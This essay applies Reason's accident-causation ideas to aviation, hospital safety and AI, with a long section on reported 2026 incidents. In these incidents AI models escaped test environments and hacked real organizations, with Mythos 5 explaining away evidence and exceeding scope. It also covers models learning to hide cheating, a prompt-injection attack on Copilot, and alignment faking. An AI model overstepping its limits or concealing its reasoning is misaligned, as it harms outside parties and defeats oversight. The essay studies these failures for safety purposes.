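The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) begins with the FAA's failures. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on recommendations about the danger. The statement also cites the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. It then lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower team's overload and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of errors in their altimeters. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

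The investigators cite Reason's 1997 book for the view that a good safety culture depends on people reporting hazards and on an organization willing to learn from the reports. In the year before the accident, the safety manager of the Army battalion's brigade received only five near-miss reports from the battalion. Three were about wildlife strikes, one was about covers left open on the ground, and one was about an off-duty event. Pilots could submit some reports anonymously, but they had no immunity from discipline. The manager told investigators that near-miss reports would have helped to reveal the danger.

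The FAA's failure was different, because it already had the information. In March 2025 the NTSB announced that existing records showed 85 occasions in about three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA also had a safety management system, a formal program for finding and reducing risks, but the NTSB concluded that the agency had not fully followed it. Somebody still has to act on the good reports that a just culture can produce. The same month, the FAA removed the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts, a change that does not depend on how well pilots fly.

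### How far back should investigators look?

In the same 1997 book, Reason himself wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" toward causes remote in time and place from the accident. Larouzee and Le Coze describe this remark as perhaps the first criticism of his model. Two years later, he asked in the title of a chapter whether the search for causes had become too wide. Young and colleagues (2004) were harsher in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, a paper on transport investigations. They warned that investigators who apply the model dogmatically can end up on a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders", even though the main cause is sometimes an ordinary human error.

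The warning is fair, because every organization has weak supervision, tight budgets and outdated procedures somewhere. It helps to ask what would have happened without each weakness. If the FAA had kept the helicopter route well away from the runway's approach path, the two aircraft would not have met there. A lighter airline schedule, which the NTSB also discusses, would only have made the collision less likely. At Vanderbilt, the cabinet's search settings contributed to the death. The failure to report the death to the state was also serious, but it cannot have contributed because it came afterwards.

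The warning also applies less to some industries than to others. Air accident investigators have the time and money to trace remote causes, whereas hospital investigators often stop too early.

### Hospitals since 2000

Two official reports brought the system approach into health policy. *To Err Is Human*, published by the US Institute of Medicine in late 1999, estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. It attributed most errors to faulty systems rather than careless individuals, and proposed halving errors within five years. The British Department of Health published *An Organisation with a Memory* in 2000, which used Reason's distinction between the person and system approaches and led to a national system for reporting incidents.

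Hospitals adopted the language of the system approach faster than they put it into practice. Kellogg and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 investigations from eight years at one American academic hospital. The investigators had proposed 731 solutions. Training was the most common type, at 20%, while process changes made up 19.6% and reinforcing an existing policy 15.2%. So about a third of the solutions were to teach staff or remind them of the rules, and the same types of event kept happening. The study covered only one hospital, but Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, also say it is not uncommon for such investigations to stop at human error.

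Even people who set out to use Reason's ideas can end up with a list of individual failings. *Tackling medication errors* (Guntschnig, Barbosa and colleagues, 2025) sorted 89 cases collected by European hospital pharmacists into 30 system errors and 59 individual ones. Members of the group had supplied the cases themselves, so the proportions are weak evidence about hospitals in general. The larger problem is that the paper put each case under one heading, while Reason thought that nearly all adverse events involve both active failures and latent conditions. Vaught's case, for example, would fit under either heading.

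Redesign is also not always better than training. Guntschnig and colleagues cite reviews that found educating prescribers reduces errors, and another that found no strong evidence that automated dispensing is safer than dispensing by hand. Computerized ordering that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions has done better. A hospital has to find out whether a particular remedy works, even when it is aimed at the system.

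### The surgical checklist

Researchers have tested one remedy, the surgical safety checklist, on a large scale. The team pauses before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the instrument count. Reason listed writing another procedure among the habits of the person approach, and a checklist can easily become just another procedure, but it is a real defense if it gets a nervous junior nurse to speak up.

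*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated after. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03).

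| Study | Hospitals | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8, in eight countries | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101, in Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |

The Ontario result is consistent with a reduction in deaths of up to about a fifth, far short of the near-halving in the first study. Several things could explain the difference. Ontario's patients were already less likely to die. Researchers helped the eight hospitals in the first study introduce the checklist, while Ontario's hospitals had to report their use of it publicly, which may have encouraged staff to tick the boxes without having the conversation. Neither study had a control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results.

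*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen et al., 2015) reports a Norwegian trial that dealt with this last problem better by randomizing the order in which surgical departments at two hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this drop could again have been due to chance. The checklist probably prevents complications where staff use it properly, but its effect on deaths is much less certain.

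### Why trends cannot settle the question

Medical care still often harms patients. In *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, Bates and colleagues (2023) examined the records of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one adverse event, meaning harm caused by care, in 23.6% of admissions. They judged that 6.8% of admissions had a preventable adverse event, and about 1% had a preventable one that was serious or worse. Duclos and colleagues (2024) later studied surgical patients at the same hospitals and found that 38% had an adverse event.

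The best-known earlier American study found adverse events in only 3.7% of admissions to New York hospitals in 1984. Bates and colleagues found a rate about six times as high, but they used a broader definition. The earlier researchers counted only harm that prolonged a stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. Patients and treatments had also changed between the studies, so the difference doesn't mean that hospitals became six times as dangerous while they were adopting Reason's ideas. Counts of reported incidents are even less useful for tracking safety over time, because a hospital that persuades its staff to report more will appear to be getting worse.

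Aviation's record is much better but no easier to interpret. Fatal accident rates were falling long before 1990, as engines, navigation and training improved. Later, warning systems for terrain and other traffic spread at the same time as just culture. The European Union noted in 2014 that the rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant for a decade, although it had required countries to run reporting systems since 2003. Reporting may still have helped, since the rate might otherwise have risen as traffic grew. Reason's warning that figures for rare accidents are noisy also applies here.

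To credit Reason's approach with improving safety, researchers would need the kind of comparison that the studies of high reliability organizations lacked. Such a comparison was feasible for the checklist because a surgical department can start using it on a chosen date. A just culture is harder to test this way because it takes years to develop, and hospitals usually change many other things while building one.

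## How AI-safety writers use Reason's ideas

AI-safety writers mostly borrow Reason's Swiss cheese model. They want several safeguards around an AI system because they don't trust any single one. They have been slower to take up his question about whether to blame the individual or the conditions. That question became a subject of active dispute in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

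### Layers of defense

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists accidents inside AI companies as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, competitive racing and AIs that escape human control. It draws on Chernobyl and the Challenger launch, and recommends the Swiss cheese model as a design principle. Its layers of defence include safety culture, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), anomaly detection, information security and transparency.

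Safety culture is an odd choice for a slice, because in Reason's theory culture is one of the conditions that open holes in all the slices. A company whose staff are afraid to raise problems will probably also run weaker red-team exercises and ignore more warnings from its anomaly detector. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss culture at length elsewhere in the chapter, so the problem is again mainly with the figure.

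Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, calculates how much an added layer of defence reduces missed hazards. Other researchers had tested AI models on spotting hazards in scientific laboratories and concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour replies that this judges a model as if it worked alone. If a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, Radpour calculates that both will miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3), compared with the 20% the researcher would miss alone.

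The multiplication is right only if the misses are independent, meaning that the assistant does no worse on the hazards the researcher overlooks than on the others. The two accuracy figures don't settle this. Out of 100 hazards, the number that slip through could be anything in this table:

| Assumption | Hazards missed by both |
|---|---|
| The assistant catches everything the researcher misses | 0 |
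| The misses are independent | 6 |
| The assistant misses 60% of what the researcher misses | 12 |
| The assistant misses everything the researcher misses | 20 |
| The researcher stops looking and relies on the assistant | 30 |

In the last case, the laboratory would have been safer without the assistant. Radpour calls correlated errors the worst case, but expects human and AI errors to be largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises. The argument is that a language model does not tire or get used to a risk. That is true, but people and models can miss the same hazard for different reasons. Models are also trained on what people have written, and people presumably write less about the hazards they overlook. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is a substantial benefit, but it doesn't show how much the doctors' and the AI's mistakes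 overlapped.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) cite Reason and ask whether different alignment methods would fail for the same reasons. Alignment methods are ways of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Dung and Mai compare seven of them against seven conditions that could make a method fail. Three of the methods that need fewer resources train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, or on supervision from someone less capable than the model. These three share almost all their failure conditions. For instance, they all assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it, and all three might fail if a model only pretended to have the right goals during training. Using them together would therefore protect people less than the number of methods suggests. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should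 often prefer a method that fails for different reasons, even if it is less reliable on its own. A hospital would have the same reason to prefer a defense that still works on an understaffed night.

Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and some entries in their summary table are questionable. They write that one method, iterated amplification, may be prone to deception and to collusion between AIs, but the table lists it as prone to neither. They also do not estimate how likely each condition is, and without those estimates nobody can calculate how much a shared weakness reduces protection.

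### Did the model fail, or the company?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers had asked models to break into fictional networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. The models got into the systems of three real organizations. A later search found a fourth incident.

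At first the company considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure (a harness is the software that runs a test). It invoked a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which closely matches Reason's system approach.

In September Anthropic revised that judgment. The July account had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Investigators now reran the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. In the most serious case, clearer signs that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away inconvenient evidence, and had pursued their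 tasks recklessly, and it now judged their conduct misaligned. The configuration error was still the proximate cause, but it had exposed "a second failure" in the models' own conduct.

Anthropic does not use Reason's vocabulary here, but the incidents fit it well. The misconfigured test environment resembles a latent condition, and such errors had gone unnoticed since at least January. The model's conduct resembles an active failure, but it also had earlier causes. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, one of them with some early tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that it could not finish. The company chose the version without these tasks because it doubted their quality, had weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and found that employees considered the version without them much more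 usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. Reason would have recognized the choice as a defensible decision, made well before the accident, that made an unsafe act more likely.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that people in AI safety largely saw that summer's incidents as an alignment crisis that would worsen as models became more capable and learned to reason covertly. Security practitioners, they write, largely saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. One such practitioner, McKerchar, had described the OpenAI breach in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* as more a story about containment than about an attacker, and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure.

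Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position that leans toward the security side. They see the incidents mainly as a security problem and want AI companies to be liable for the actions of their agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. But they don't think decades-old security methods will be enough as agents improve, and they agree with the safety community that research and new policy are urgent. They expect extra money to do more good if spent on controlling agents than on aligning them, and they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

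The person approach doesn't quite match the alignment camp's view, nor does the system approach quite match the security camp's. A model's dispositions come largely from its training, so anyone who calls the model misaligned is also criticizing the company that trained it. A charge of negligence can also follow the person approach, blaming an executive instead of a nurse.

The incentives also differ from those in a hospital, where managers can protect the institution by blaming the nurse. An AI company's product is the model, so a wrong setting in a test is probably less embarrassing for the company than a reckless model. Anthropic's revision therefore went against its interests, which is some reason to believe it, although the company was investigating itself. It had also signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

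According to Anthropic, the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The harm would at least have been smaller if the models had stopped when the evidence mounted. Each failure was a necessary part of what happened, so it is not very useful to argue about which was the real cause. A separate case helps show that the model's conduct mattered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Nobody had misconfigured anything, though a critic could still fault the institute for allowing the access, which is no longer its standard practice.

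### Safety and the whole organization

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on AI safety focuses too much on the model. They treat safety as a property of the whole system of people, incentives, organizations and machines. An accident can happen even when every component meets its specification, so a good score on a safety benchmark doesn't show that a hospital or a bank can use the model safely. They look for organizational hazards, such as constant time pressure, the suppression of bad news, and incentives to release products rather than check them.

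They also warn that people tend to blame whichever human is nearest. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a woman with a bicycle. As in Vaught's case, prosecutors charged the last person who could have prevented the death. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the woman.

This correction is valuable because an investigator who looked only at Mythos 5 would not learn that the company had weighed usability against caution when it chose which version to release. But the model's properties matter too, and Kroll and colleagues sometimes overstate their case. For example, they write that the Chernobyl investigation found no case of operators deviating from procedure, but the IAEA's 1992 report found that the operators had broken the rule about control rods.

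They also dismiss the Swiss cheese model as an older idea in which failure "is assumed to be random". Reason wrote the opposite in the BMJ article, where he used the recurrent patterns in mishaps to argue against the person approach. The criticism does apply to some people who borrow his model and multiply miss rates, such as 0.2 by 0.3, because this assumes that the misses coincide only by chance.

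### Is a model like a person who errs?

Reason's case for changing working conditions starts from the premise that nobody can change human nature. Developers can change a model, which weakens the analogy. Retraining a nurse affects only that nurse, but retraining a model changes something that its developers built and that every later user will depend on, so correcting the model is partly a system remedy. None of the writers discussed here puts it this way, but it seems to follow from how companies make and distribute models.

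There is some evidence that such corrections work. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more of the tasks that teach boundaries, and the average severity of biased reasoning was 4.1 out of 10 for Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the other version. But the company never found a single root cause, and its earlier worry about laziness shows how poorly developers can predict the effects of a change in training. A company that retrained its model but left its test environments alone would also be repeating the hospital's mistake of correcting the individual without changing the conditions that contributed to the error.

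Reason's substitution test works surprisingly well on models because investigators can carry it out. Anthropic put eight models through a simulated version of the most serious incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the other seven did so in between 12% and 39%. The other models could therefore have done the same, but were much less likely to. The exact rates deserve caution because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, and any model that believed it was in a simulation was correct.

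A company can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same dispositions, whereas a person's bad habits are confined to that person. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model attacked the same real company in four separate runs of a single test. Copies do not always act alike, as the 9 runs out of 43 in the British test show. Still, if every copy has about a one-in-five chance of overstepping in some situation, the same error will keep recurring wherever that situation arises. A second copy would probably be a poor check on the first, for the same reason that a nurse is a poor check on her own reading of a label. But one correction can reach every copy, and a few dozen test runs can reveal a tendency that a hospital might need years of incident reports to notice.

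Intention is harder to deal with. The first question in Reason's culpability test is whether the person meant to cause harm, and a model's actions do not show this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action does not prove misalignment because the model may have had a benign reason. It adds that researchers looking into worrying behavior have mostly found benign explanations. At Anthropic, however, closer study pointed away from a benign explanation.

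### Reporting errors without a witness

Reason wanted a just culture mainly because people who fear punishment keep quiet. An AI agent's actions can be logged without anyone having to confess. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need to use these logs. It draws on methods such as HFACS, from aviation, to trace an incident through three types of cause. System factors come from training and design. Contextual factors include the task, the agent's tools and the information it meets. These two produce the third type, cognitive errors, which are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. Ezell and colleagues stress that these categories classify behavior and do not imply a human-like mind.

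They want developers to keep complete activity logs, records of changes to the system, and details of the tools the agent used. They illustrate the need with a 2025 case in which researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential information. The public record does not show whether Copilot failed to recognize the hidden instructions as malicious, or recognized them and complied anyway. Reason would call the first an error, while the second is closer to a violation. The two may need different remedies.

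HFACS has a level for organizational influences, but none of the three categories in Ezell and colleagues' framework is specifically for the company. An investigator using their framework could record that a model lacked some training, but would have no obvious place to record why managers left it out.

A model's own account of its actions is also less reliable than a log. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see the answers. This resembles confidential reporting, although it doesn't show that the model feared punishment. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment closer to Reason's objection to blame. When developers penalized models for writing about cheating in their reasoning, the models could learn to hide the cheating, so punishment can apparently cut off information even when no frightened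 employee is involved.

People also have to keep the logs, read them and tell others what they found. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which usually leave out the logs, and that developers have little incentive to share everything they learn. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the investigations. Anthropic's case supports both requests. Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI published its own incident, and its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, missed the fourth incident. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.
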